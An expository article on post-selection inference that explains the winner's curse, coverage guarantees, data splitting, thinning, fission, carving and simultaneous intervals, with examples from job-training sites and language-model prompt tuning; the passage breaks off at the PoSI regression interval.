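# Post-selection inference: statistical guarantees for estimates chosen as the best

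## Why the estimate of a selected best is too high, and what an interval can promise

Post-selection inference is the part of statistics that deals with questions people choose after looking at the data. For example, a company scores sixteen prompts for a language model and announces the accuracy of the best one, or an economist compares a job-training programme across thirteen sites and recommends the site with the largest gain in earnings. In both cases, the same data are used to pick the winner and to estimate how good it is. As a result, the winner's estimate is too high on average, a bias called the winner's curse, and the usual confidence interval around it contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level.

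The candidates are the things being compared, such as prompts, sites or regression models. A selection rule is the procedure for using the data to choose which candidate or candidates to report, and the selector is whoever or whatever applies it. The target is the true quantity that the reported estimate approximates. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures its target 95% of the time over many repetitions of the study. That frequency is the interval's coverage. The textbook method assumes that someone fixed the candidate before the data came in.

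Harold Hotelling warned in 1940 against picking the most significant of many results and treating it as the only one, in a passage that Kuchibhotla, Kolassa and Kuffner quote early in their review, *Post-Selection Inference*. The economist Tjalling Koopmans wrote in 1949 that "we constantly take hints from the data regarding the choice of hypotheses", though he knew that this weakens the tests. Leo Breiman called the habit "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) cites Koopmans and Breiman and adds recent evidence that the habit persists in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. Between 2003 and 2006, Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher showed that no estimate, made from the data, of how an estimator behaves after selection is reliable across the whole range of true values that the data leave open. Their result,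 which Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Post-Model-Selection Inference* (2019) summarizes, rules out the most natural repair, which would build the interval from such an estimate. The methods in use today, some of them decades older than this result, do not need that estimate. They keep some data away from the selector, widen the intervals to allow for every possible choice, or condition on the choice that the selector made.

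### The size of the bias

Each candidate $k = 1, \dots, K$ has a true value $\mu_k$ and an estimate $Y_k = \mu_k + \sigma Z_k$, where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal errors and $\sigma$ is the standard error. The selector reports the candidate $\hat k$ with the highest estimate. The target is therefore $\mu_{\hat k}$, which is random because $\hat k$ depends on the data.

Each $Y_k$ is unbiased here, but choosing the highest one introduces bias. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) explains that an option is more likely to win when its estimate happens to be too high. Running a good randomized trial at every site therefore doesn't remove this bias.

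The cleanest case is the one where all $K$ candidates are equally good, with common value $\mu$. The reported number is then $\mu + \sigma \max_k Z_k$, and its average excess over the truth is $\sigma\kappa_K$, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normals. All $K$ errors lie below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\phi$ its density, so

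$$\kappa_K = \int z\,K\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz .$$

This comes to about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. Many texts use the shortcut $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, but it gives 1.67 for $K=4$ and is only good for large $K$, as Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out. (Their subject is language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score better.)

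Suppose sixteen prompts would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and the company scores each prompt on its own sample of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points. The best score will average $70 + 1.77 \times 4.6$, or about 78%, which looks like an eight-point improvement even though all the prompts are equally good. The excess would be 4.7 points with four prompts, and about four points with sixteen prompts and 400 questions each.

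Usually all the prompts are scored on the same questions, which reduces the overestimate. An easy batch of questions raises every score together and gives no prompt an advantage. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average excess falls to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\kappa_K$.

Real candidates also differ in quality. Hu and Tang treat the true values as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and write $e$ for the standard deviation of the part of the noise that candidates don't share. The winner's estimate is then too high by

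$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K ,$$

while its real advantage over the average candidate is $s^2\kappa_K/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. If the sixteen prompts vary in true accuracy by as much as the noise, 4.6 points, both quantities equal 5.7 points. So selection does find a better prompt. It just reports twice the real advantage.

### How often the plain interval misses

The plain 95% interval is $Y_{\hat k} \pm 1.96\sigma$. For the best of $K$ equal candidates, it contains the target when the largest of the $K$ errors lies between $-1.96$ and $1.96$, which has probability $0.975^K - 0.025^K$. The second term is negligible unless $K$ is very small. Coverage is 67% for sixteen candidates and 8% for a hundred. In nearly all the misses, the entire interval lies above the target.

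Two candidates are an exception, because the formula gives a coverage of $0.975^2 - 0.025^2$, which is exactly 0.95. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (Benjamini, Hechtlinger and Stark, 2019) proves that the plain interval for the larger of two estimates has at least its stated coverage whatever the true values, provided that the errors are symmetric and exchangeable (swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged). The estimate is still biased upward. With two equal candidates, the interval misses too often on one side and hardly ever on the other, and these two differences from the expected miss rate cancel. A method can therefore correct the bias without correcting the coverage, or the coverage without the bias.

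Neufeld and colleagues simulated a hundred candidates with $\sigma = 1$. Ninety-nine had a true value of 0, and the other had a true value of 0 (no signal), 3.5 (medium) or 7 (strong). Over 2,000 datasets at each setting, the plain 90% interval for the winner covered its target 0.85% of the time with no signal, 77.9% with medium signal and 88.8% with strong signal. The no-signal figure is close to the 0.6% predicted by the formula for equal candidates, $0.95^{100}$. The same pattern appeared in more elaborate problems. When an algorithm split the data into two regions and the interval was for the mean of the higher one, coverage was 36% without signal and 91% with strong signal.

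The bias nearly disappears when one candidate is far better than the rest. A candidate seven standard errors above the others wins almost every time, so selecting it from the data is almost the same as naming it in advance. At 3.5 standard errors it still wins most of the time, and the bias comes from the datasets in which noise puts a worthless candidate first. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, state the general rule that the bias is worst when many candidates are nearly tied for first place.

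Real problems fall at different points on this scale. In simulations matched to the published estimates from the thirteen-site job-training experiment that Andrews and colleagues study, the winning site's estimated effect was too high about 85% of the time, and the plain 95% interval covered the true effect about 80% of the time. That is a real distortion, though far milder than in the no-signal case. The winning programme also did badly when the government tried it elsewhere, and their corrected analysis finds the gap too large for the winner's curse alone to explain. Prompt tuning can be much closer to the no-signal case, because the candidates are often rewrites of one instruction. With sixteen scoring questions, Hu and Tang found that the best rewrite's lead over its batch average, when measured again on separate questions, was between 1% and 51% of the original lead, depending on the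 model and task.

### Four guarantees and how they are related

"Valid after selection" can mean several things. Here $C_k$ is the interval that a method gives candidate $k$, and $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will tolerate, such as 5%.

- Unconditional coverage: $P(\mu_{\hat k} \in C_{\hat k}) \ge 1-\alpha$. The probability averages over everything that the rule might have selected.
- Conditional coverage: $P(\mu_k \in C_k \mid \hat k = k) \ge 1-\alpha$ for every $k$. Throw away all the datasets in which some other candidate won; among those that remain, the interval must still have its stated coverage.
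- Simultaneous coverage: $P(\mu_k \in C_k \text{ for every } k) \ge 1-\alpha$. All the intervals must be right at once, including those that nobody reports.
- False coverage rate (FCR): $E[V/\max(R,1)] \le \alpha$, where the selector reports $R$ intervals and $V$ of them miss. This is the expected share of wrong intervals among those reported, and it counts as zero when the selector reports none.

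Simultaneous coverage implies unconditional coverage under any selection rule, because if every interval contains its target, so does the selected one. The best-known way to achieve simultaneous coverage is the Bonferroni correction, which limits the error rate of each of the $K$ intervals to $\alpha/K$. Simultaneous coverage also bounds the FCR, since the share of selected intervals that miss their targets is at most one, and is above zero only when at least one interval misses.

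Conditional coverage also implies unconditional coverage, because the overall coverage is a weighted average of the coverages given each possible winner. If none of these is below 95%, the average can't be either. Unconditional coverage does not imply conditional coverage, however. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) gives the example of a study that reports on red meat and heart disease with probability 0.9 and on statins and heart disease otherwise. Its intervals miss 2% of the time for red meat and 30% of the time for statins. The overall miss rate is 4.8%, which is within 5%, but the intervals are unreliable for a reader who cares about statins.

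Simultaneous coverage does not guarantee conditional coverage, even though it looks like the most demanding of the four. Neufeld and colleagues gave one candidate a true value of 4 and all the others 0, then applied 90% Bonferroni intervals. These covered the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall. Coverage was essentially 100% when the truly best candidate won, but fell to 81.1% when another did, because a candidate with a true value of 0 can beat one with a true value of 4 only when its own error is large. The plain interval covered none of these false winners. They conclude that conditional coverage should be the goal, because with an unconditional guarantee, someone who adopts the wrong programme is also likely to have the wrong idea of how well it works.

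I don't think this settles the matter, and neither do they, because they concede that the conditional requirement can be so strict that it leaves almost no statistical power.

Andrews and colleagues recommend conditional intervals only where there is a specific need for them, because they tend to be wider. Fithian and colleagues favour conditioning in general, but accept that controlling an average error rate may be better when there are many candidates and none is of individual interest, as when thousands of genetic variants are being considered for follow-up. The case for conditioning is strongest when someone will act on one particular winner.

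Fithian and colleagues prove that conditional coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ keeps the FCR at or below $\alpha$ if the coverage holds given both that the candidate was selected and how many were selected. With $R$ intervals on the list, the expected number of misses is then at most $\alpha R$, and dividing by $R$ gives $\alpha$. Coverage given only that the candidate was selected is not enough. For example, if a rule reports all nineteen candidates with correct intervals half the time, and one candidate at random with a wrong interval the other half, any given candidate's interval is wrong in only one in twenty of the datasets that select it. The FCR is still 50%, because every error occurs when the list has only one interval. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, make a similar distinction for prediction intervals, between coverage given the selected set and coverage given only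 that one unit is in it.

The FCR equals the unconditional miss rate when a rule always reports exactly one winner, but it can be a weak guarantee when the rule sometimes reports nothing. Suppose a researcher estimates one effect with standard error 1 and tests it only if the estimate exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the true effect is zero, Fithian and colleagues calculate that the usual cutoff of 1.96 gives a false positive in 5% of all studies but in 16% of the tests actually run. The FCR of the matching interval stays within 5% because a study that reports no interval counts as a success. Their principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked" is stricter, because it requires controlling the error rate among the tests actually run.

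In long lists, intervals that control the FCR miss the true value at the right rate on average, but too often for the highest-ranked candidates and too rarely for the middling ones, according to *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017). Benjamini and colleagues note that, in practice, if a laboratory screens many molecules, reports ten with FCR control and takes one or two of them further, it has no guarantee for those one or two.

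### Where an optimizer differs from the analyst

Most of this theory assumes an analyst with a list of candidates, a dataset and a rule for choosing one candidate. An optimizer is a selector that automatically searches for the highest score, such as a training algorithm, a prompt tuner or an AI agent that analyses data. It can depart from this setup in four ways. Human analysts sometimes do too, but less often and on a smaller scale.

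A selection procedure may search a set too large to list. Simultaneous intervals remain valid however a candidate is chosen and however often the choice is revised, as Kuchibhotla and colleagues stress, but only if the set of candidates is fixed beforehand. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ possible twenty-word prompts. A Bonferroni correction over all of them is possible in theory, but it makes the interval nearly ten times as wide as the uncorrected one. When the behaviour of a policy (a rule that maps a situation or prompt to an action or response) depends on continuous weights, there is no finite number of candidates to correct for.

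Conditional coverage depends on knowing which datasets would have led to the same choice, but the selection rule may not be written down. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, show why no method can guarantee conditional coverage without that knowledge. If the selector reports a candidate only when its interval lies wholly above zero, and the true value is zero or less, every reported interval is wrong, whatever method produced it. An analyst who changes the model because a result looks odd is following an unwritten rule. With an AI agent, one can rerun it on altered data and see what it picks, but nobody can tell from its code which datasets would lead to the same choice.

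An optimizer also tends to reuse the same data. In the $K$-candidate model, the candidates are fixed before they are scored. A tuner that proposes new prompts based on earlier scores breaks that assumption, because the later candidates depend on the noise in those scores. Hu and Tang let their systems reuse one set of questions over many rounds. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. They note that their formulas, which assume fresh questions each time, do not apply once questions are reused.

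Finally, the search may reach candidates that the scoring instrument misjudges. In the basic model, $Y_k$ is right on average. Suppose instead that $Y_k = \mu_k + b_k + \sigma Z_k$, where $b_k$ is the instrument's own error for candidate $k$. Selection then favours large $b_k$ as well as lucky noise, and more data shrinks only the noise. The instrument might be a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. Hu and Tang describe the over-optimization of reward models as the counterpart of the winner's curse in their loops, but the remedy for the winner's curse doesn't remove a reward model's error. In their loops, 64 questions that had played no part in selection were enough to remove the average bias from the reported gain. Fresh prompts scored by the same reward model would leave $b_k$ in place, and a valid interval would then cover the proxy score, $\mu_k + b_k$,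 when the user wanted $\mu_k$.

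## Data splitting: keeping evidence the selector never sees

When nobody can collect new data to check a winner, the analyst can set aside some of the existing data before the search begins. This is called sample splitting, and Neufeld and colleagues trace it back to at least a 1975 note by the statistician David Cox. The analyst randomly divides the independent observations into a selection part and a holdout. The selector searches the selection part by any method and reports a candidate. The analyst opens the holdout only after that, and uses it alone to compute the textbook interval for the candidate.

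### Why any selection rule will do

Let $D_1$ be the selection part, $D_2$ the holdout and $S(D_1)$ the candidate that the selector picks. Let $C_k(D_2)$ be the textbook interval for candidate $k$, which covers $\mu_k$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ when $k$ is fixed in advance.

Suppose the selection data take some particular value $d$. The reported candidate is then fixed at $k = S(d)$. Because the two parts are independent, knowing $d$ doesn't change the distribution of $D_2$. Therefore

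$$P\big(\mu_{S(D_1)} \in C_{S(D_1)}(D_2) \mid D_1 = d\big) = P\big(\mu_k \in C_k(D_2)\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

This is true for every $d$. Averaging over the values of $d$ that lead to selecting candidate $k$ gives conditional coverage, which implies unconditional coverage.

The proof requires only that $S$ not depend on $D_2$. The selector can be a hunch, a neural network or an AI agent that behaves differently on every run. It can also invent candidates after seeing $D_1$, so the candidates don't have to be listed in advance. Splitting therefore works for optimizers whose selection rules nobody can write down and whose search spaces are too large to correct for, both of which cause problems for other methods.

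If the selector reports several candidates, each interval has its stated coverage given the whole list, which keeps the false coverage rate at or below $\alpha$. A user who wants all $R$ intervals to be right at once needs a Bonferroni correction for $R$ intervals, however many candidates the selector searched.

In the lecture slides *Selective Inference*, García Rasines adds that splitting is less sensitive to a wrong statistical model than methods that condition on the selection event. Those methods often rely on a normal approximation in the far tail, where it is poor, whereas the holdout interval uses the approximation under ordinary conditions.

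### What the holdout costs

Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity. For independent observations from one distribution, it is proportional to their number. If the analyst uses a share $\varepsilon$ of them for selection, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the information remains for inference, and the interval is $1/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ times as wide as one from all the data. An even split makes it 1.41 times as wide, and using three quarters for selection makes it twice as wide.

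The choice of $\varepsilon$ also affects how good the winner is. Suppose a company has 400 questions and sixteen prompts, whose true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The example assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, although sharing questions would make the choice somewhat easier. Hu and Tang's formula for the real advantage of a selected candidate gives the third column below.

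| Questions used to choose | Questions held back | Winner's real advantage over the average prompt | 95% interval for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 2.9 points | ± 5.2 points |
| 200 | 200 | 3.6 points | ± 6.4 points |
| 300 | 100 | 4.0 points | ± 9.0 points |
| 360 | 40 | 4.1 points | ± 14.2 points |

Choosing with all 400 questions would raise the advantage only to 4.2 points and leave no questions for measuring it. In this example, going beyond an even split is not worthwhile, because another hundred selection questions improve the winner by 0.4 points but widen the interval by 2.6 points on each side. Splitting does save some computation, since only the winner has to be tested on the held-back questions.

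Splitting withholds the same amount of data from the interval whether the candidates are close or far apart. If one prompt is twenty points better than the rest, a few dozen questions would usually identify it, but the interval still ignores everything in the selection part.

### When there is nothing to split

Data splitting requires several observations of each candidate. Suppose an analyst has only one published estimate for each of a hundred treatments and no patient records. Choosing the best of fifty treatments and holding back the other fifty would not help, because the held-back estimates contain no information about the chosen treatment.

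Splitting the cells doesn't help when the groups being compared come from clustering, as Neufeld and colleagues explain. A biologist may sort cells into two types by their gene activity and then test which genes differ between the types. If the cells are split, the clustering labels only those in the selection part, and assigning the held-out cells to clusters requires using the same measurements that the test needs.

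Data thinning gets round this by dividing each number in two. Suppose $Y \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$ with $\sigma$ known. The analyst draws artificial noise $\zeta \sim N(0,\ \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2)$, independent of $Y$, and computes

$$Y^{\text{sel}} = \varepsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y^{\text{inf}} = (1-\varepsilon)Y - \zeta .$$

The two parts add up to $Y$, and their means are $\varepsilon\mu$ and $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$. The variance of the first is $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 = \varepsilon\sigma^2$, and the same calculation gives $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$ for the second. Their covariance is

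$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 - \operatorname{Var}(\zeta) = 0 .$$

The two parts are jointly normal with zero covariance, so they are independent. The analyst can thin all hundred estimates, select a winner using the values of $Y^{\text{sel}}$, and estimate the winner's true value by $Y^{\text{inf}}/(1-\varepsilon)$. This estimate has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\varepsilon)$, the same as with splitting.

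For example, suppose an estimate is 6 with a standard error of 2, and $\varepsilon = 1/2$. The artificial noise then has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise draw is 0.4, the selector receives 3.4 and the analyst keeps the remaining 2.6. Doubling 2.6 gives an estimate of 5.2, with a 95% interval of ± 5.5, compared with ± 3.9 for the original estimate.

The covariance formula also shows why the variance must be known. If the analyst uses a value of $\sigma$ that is too small, the artificial noise is too weak and the covariance is positive. Some of the noise that helped a candidate win is then also present in the part meant to check it. García Rasines reports that an estimated variance works quite well in practice if it is reasonably accurate.

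Thinning has two advantages over splitting even where both are possible. It doesn't require independent observations, so it can divide a time series. It also divides the information more evenly than a random split, which may put the most informative observations on one side. García Rasines simulated regressions with 200 observations and 1,000 candidate predictors, and used half the information for selection. On a normalized measure of how many real predictors the selection found, splitting scored 0.49 and the added-noise method scored 0.82.

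Poisson, binomial and gamma data, among others, can also be thinned. A single right-or-wrong answer can't.

### Fission and carving

Data fission and data carving relax different parts of the splitting recipe.

| Method | What the selector sees | What the interval uses | What it conditions on | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Some observations | The other observations | Everything the selector saw | That the observations are independent |
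| Thinning | A noisy version of each observation | An independent remainder | Everything the selector saw | The type of distribution and, for normal data, its variance |
| Fission | A noisy version of each observation | A remainder that depends on it | Everything the selector saw | How the remainder behaves, given what the selector saw |
| Carving | Some observations | All the observations | Only the choice | Which selection data lead to that choice |

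Fission makes a division possible where no independent one exists. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $\theta$. The analyst can show the selector a corrupted copy of the result, flipped with a known probability $q$ below one half, and keep the original. The two are dependent, so the interval has to use the distribution of the original given the copy. If the copy reads "correct", the odds that the original is correct are

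$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

This holds whatever the selector did with the copies, so fission, like splitting, works with an opaque selector. Estimation afterwards is difficult because the target is usually an average of $\theta$ over many questions, while the data now give information about altered odds. Neufeld and colleagues warn that recovering the target from such a conditional distribution can be surprisingly hard, and standard software doesn't do it.

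Researchers tried thinning and fission on gene counts from 1,000 blood cells of a single type, where clustering should find no real differences. Ordinary tests on the same data used for clustering gave far too many small p-values. Thinning removed much of the problem but not all of it, probably because the counts didn't follow the assumed distributions. Fission, which allows for some of the resulting dependence, did slightly better. Scientists may also dislike that, with either method, two people who analyse the same dataset can find different cell types because their random draws differ.

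Carving addresses the waste in splitting. The selector still sees only $D_1$, but the interval uses all the data, conditional on the fact that $D_1$ led to this choice. The information in the full dataset has three parts:

$$I(D_1, D_2) = I(S) + E\big[I(D_1 \mid S)\big] + I(D_2).$$

The data contain three kinds of information: what the choice reveals, what remains in the selection data $D_1$ once the choice is known, and the holdout. Splitting uses only the holdout for inference, while carving also uses what remains in $D_1$. If a candidate needed an average above zero to qualify and had one far above it, learning that it qualified gives almost no information, so nearly all the information in $D_1$ is still available. Fithian and colleagues proved that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting.

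However, carving requires the analyst to know which versions of $D_1$ would have produced the same choice. This rules out most AI agents and any analyst who improvises. Carved intervals can also be very long. Neufeld and colleagues note that the holdout guarantees a minimum amount of information when all observations come from one distribution. But García Rasines shows that the expected length of carved intervals is generally infinite when each observation has its own mean, because the holdout contains no information about the means of the observations used for selection.

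### A comparison on regression trees

A regression tree sorts observations into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions about their characteristics, such as whether a patient is over sixty. Researchers use these trees to find groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment, and then want to know the average response in each group.

Neufeld and colleagues simulated datasets with 200 observations and 20 covariates, only three of which affected the outcome. These covariates defined four true regions with mean outcomes of 0, $\beta$, $\beta$ and $2\beta$, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5. The signal $\beta$ was 1 (weak), 2 (medium) or 5 (strong), with 1,000 datasets for each. Every method fitted a tree with four groups and gave a 90% interval for the mean of each group. Splitting and thinning used 50%, 75% or 90% of the information to fit the tree. The comparison also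 included the plain method, full conditional inference (which uses all the data both to fit the tree and to compute the intervals, and conditions on the resulting tree) and a version of full conditional inference that adds noise to the tree-fitting.

The plain method reached 90% coverage only when the signal was strong, while the others reached it at every signal strength.

Selection quality was the agreement between the estimated groups and the true ones. The plain and full conditional methods tied for best, since both fit the same tree to all the data. Splitting and thinning found the groups about equally well, and both improved as they used more of the data's information for selection.

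The methods differed more clearly in interval length. Splitting sometimes gave infinitely long intervals, because a group in the tree may contain no held-out observations. The smallest true region holds about 8% of the observations, so the chance that no held-out observation falls in it is about 19% with 20 held out and under 2% with 50. Thinning avoids this problem because it holds out part of every observation, though in the simulation it used the true noise variance.

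A finite interval may still be too wide to be useful. For that smallest region, a thinned 90% interval is about 2.9 units long with an even division between selection and inference, and 6.5 units long when 90% goes to selection. With a weak signal, the true means of all four regions lie between 0 and 2, so both intervals are wider than that entire range.

Intervals from splitting and thinning did not get shorter as the signal grew stronger. Full conditional inference often gave extremely long intervals when the signal was weak, but their median length fell below that of the other two methods as the signal grew. The version with added noise avoided the extreme lengths and gave shorter intervals than splitting or thinning for the same selection quality. This version needs a method built for the particular tree algorithm, though, whereas splitting would work just as well if a person had drawn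 the groups by eye.

### SIREN: repeated splits for tuned language models

A single split wastes data, and its result depends on how the data happen to be divided. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose SIREN, a protocol that averages over many splits. A tuner first searches for good prompts on its own set of questions. SIREN then freezes a shortlist of the prompts the tuner kept, ten or six in the main experiments, and brings in a separate pool of questions.

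SIREN then divides the pool in half at random, ten times. In split $r$, one half gives each prompt $k$ a selection score $s_{rk}$ and the other gives it a held-out score $t_{rk}$. SIREN doesn't simply take the prompt with the highest selection score. It gives every prompt a weight, and averages the weighted held-out scores over the $R$ splits:

$$q_{rk} = \frac{e^{s_{rk}/\tau}}{\sum_\ell e^{s_{r\ell}/\tau}}, \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_k q_{rk}\,t_{rk}.$$

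This soft selection corresponds to deploying one prompt at random, with probabilities $q_{rk}$. A smaller temperature $\tau$ puts more weight on the top scorers.

To build the interval, SIREN computes how much each question contributes to $\hat\theta$. Questions in the held-out half contribute directly, and those in the selection half contribute through the weights. SIREN then randomly reweights these contributions 2,000 times, without rerunning the tuner, to estimate how much the result would vary with other questions.

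In a simulation with fifty equally good prompts and 500 questions, the ordinary 95% interval around the highest score covered its target 49.3% of the time, and whenever it missed, the whole interval was too high. SIREN's interval covered its target 94.4% of the time. Another simulation compared two equally good systems, one with fifty prompts to choose from and the other with three. Comparing their best scores on the same questions favoured the first system 94% of the time.

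Zhang and colleagues then tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The two subjects, eleven open-weight models, two tuners and four search budgets gave 176 combinations. SIREN's estimates differed from its target by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 1.85 points for the highest score in the pool. SIREN correctly indicated whether the tuned system beat the untuned default in 167 combinations, and the highest score did so in 109.

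Most of that difference comes from the choice of target, not the winner's curse. The target is the performance of SIREN's own soft rule, which gives better prompts only slightly more weight at the temperature used, $\tau = 1$. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, times the weight of one with 30%. The target is therefore close to the average accuracy of the shortlist.

For the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, after random search with the smallest budget, the soft rule's target was 21.3% and the best prompt scored 32.4%. Choosing the top prompt on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other half gave an average of 32.3% over ten splits, so the best prompt really was about eleven points above the soft rule's target.

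SIREN's advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared each estimate with the target of its own rule. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each was right about the default in 165 cases. With at most ten prompts and more than a thousand questions, the winner's curse was small. When the rule picked the top prompt, averaging over ten splits instead of using one reduced the average error from 1.28 points to 0.56.

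A team that plans to deploy its top prompt would want SIREN's interval for a rule that always picks the highest-scoring prompt, but the theorem behind the interval doesn't cover such a rule. The theorem assumes that small changes in the selection scores cause small, predictable changes in the weights. Under this rule, a small change in the scores usually has no effect but occasionally switches the winner. The calculation of each question's contribution accounts for the cases with no effect but not for the switches.

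Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation with two prompts. When one prompt was better by roughly four or five percentage points, the hard-choice interval underestimated the true variation by about 15%, and its coverage fell to 89.8%. Coverage was close to 95% when the prompts were identical, because switching between them changed nothing, and when the gap was large enough to make switches rare. With soft selection at a temperature of 0.1, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% throughout.

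A single split works with a hard choice of prompt because the interval is for the one prompt that the selection half picked. Smoothness matters in SIREN because the same question can be used for selection in one split and evaluation in another, and because the target averages over the prompts that might have won. I think the single split is the better tool for a team with one prompt to ship and enough questions to spare.

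### Conditions on the holdout

Held-out results must not influence the selection, but information about them can leak into it before anyone has named a candidate. Neufeld and colleagues used the full dataset to decide which 1,000 genes to keep in their gene analysis, which they acknowledge is mild double use of the data. Putting near-copies of a question in both halves also breaks the independence that the proof requires, as does trying several random splits and reporting the most favorable one. The holdout becomes selection data if a team gets a disappointing score on it, returns to tuning and tests again on the same questions.

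The held-out scores must also measure the target itself, because the interval covers only the average of the recorded score on cases like those in the holdout. A holdout of exam questions gives a valid interval for accuracy on similar exam questions, which may differ from accuracy on customers' requests. If a reward model supplies the scores, the interval covers only the average proxy score, however large the holdout.

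## Simultaneous inference: intervals that hold whatever is selected

With simultaneous inference, selection can use all the data, unlike with data splitting. The analyst lists the candidates in advance and makes their intervals wide enough that, with probability 95%, every interval contains its target.

### Bonferroni and the largest error

The Bonferroni correction lets each of the $K$ intervals miss with probability $\alpha/K$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

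$$P(\text{some interval misses}) \le K \times \frac{\alpha}{K} = \alpha .$$

This is true regardless of how the candidates' errors depend on one another. For normally distributed estimates, the half-width is $z_{1-\alpha/(2K)}$ standard errors, where $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $q$.

| Candidates | Half-width of each 95% interval, in standard errors | Data needed to get back to the uncorrected width |
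|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1 × |
| 10 | 2.81 | 2.1 × |
| 1 thousand | 4.06 | 4.3 × |
| 1 million | 5.45 | 7.7 × |
| 1 trillion | 7.53 | 14.8 × |

The half-width grows slowly with $K$ because large normal errors are rare. The chance of an error beyond $z$ standard errors shrinks roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$, so $z$ only has to grow like $\sqrt{2\ln K}$.

The bottom rows rely on the far tail of the normal distribution, which may be a poor approximation for an average of a few hundred right-or-wrong answers. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For scores between 0 and 1 averaged over $n$ independent questions, it gives a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln(2K/\alpha)/(2n)}$. With a million prompts and 1,000 questions, this half-width is 9.4 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the normal interval at 70% accuracy.

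Splitting the data evenly makes the interval 1.41 times as wide, as does a Bonferroni correction for nine candidates. Bonferroni therefore gives the shorter interval for fewer than nine candidates, and splitting does for more than nine. Splitting leaves only half the data for choosing the best candidate, while Bonferroni allows all of it to be used.

Bonferroni is wasteful when the errors are correlated. The exact correction uses the largest standardized error,

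$$M = \max_k \frac{|Y_k-\mu_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is candidate $k$'s standard error. If $M$ exceeds $q$ with probability $\alpha$, the intervals $Y_k \pm q\sigma_k$ all contain their targets with probability $1-\alpha$, because they all do so exactly when $M \le q$. For ten independent candidates $q$ is 2.80, hardly less than Bonferroni's 2.81. If all the candidates share the same error, $q$ is 1.96 however many there are. Real prompts answering the same questions fall somewhere in between. Andrews and colleagues call the resulting interval for the winner the projection interval.

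When the correlations are unknown, the analyst can find $q$ with the bootstrap, as the review by Kuchibhotla and colleagues describes. For prompts, this means drawing questions at random, with replacement, from the original set and recomputing every prompt's score, which doesn't require running any prompt again. The analyst divides each score's change by its standard error and records the largest absolute value. After a few thousand repetitions, $q$ is the 95th percentile of the recorded values. For dependent data such as time series, the analyst resamples blocks of consecutive observations.

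### Regression coefficients that change with the model

The candidates are less obvious in a regression. An analyst with $p$ possible predictors of an outcome typically drops some and reports coefficients for the rest. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) treats each predictor's coefficient in each possible submodel as a separate target, because the coefficient's meaning depends on which other predictors are in the model.

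They give the example of predicting who will buy a high-tech gadget. Younger people may be less likely to buy it overall, but more likely than older people with the same income. The coefficient of age then has opposite signs in the model with age alone and the model with age and income. Neither coefficient is wrong, because the first compares people of different ages overall and the second compares people of different ages with the same income.

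For a submodel $M$, the targets are the coefficients that would best fit the outcomes' true means $\mu$ by least squares,

$$\beta_M = \arg\min_b \|\mu - X_M b\|^2 ,$$

where $X_M$ holds the values of the predictors in $M$. This definition works even if no linear model is correct. Each predictor appears in $2^{p-1}$ submodels, so there are up to $p2^{p-1}$ targets. Ten predictors give 5,120.

The method of Berk and colleagues, known as PoSI (for post-selection inference), gives the coefficient of predictor $j$ in submodel $M$ the interval

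$$\hat\beta_{j\cdot M} \pm K_{\text{PoSI}}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\|X_{j\cdot M}\|}.$$

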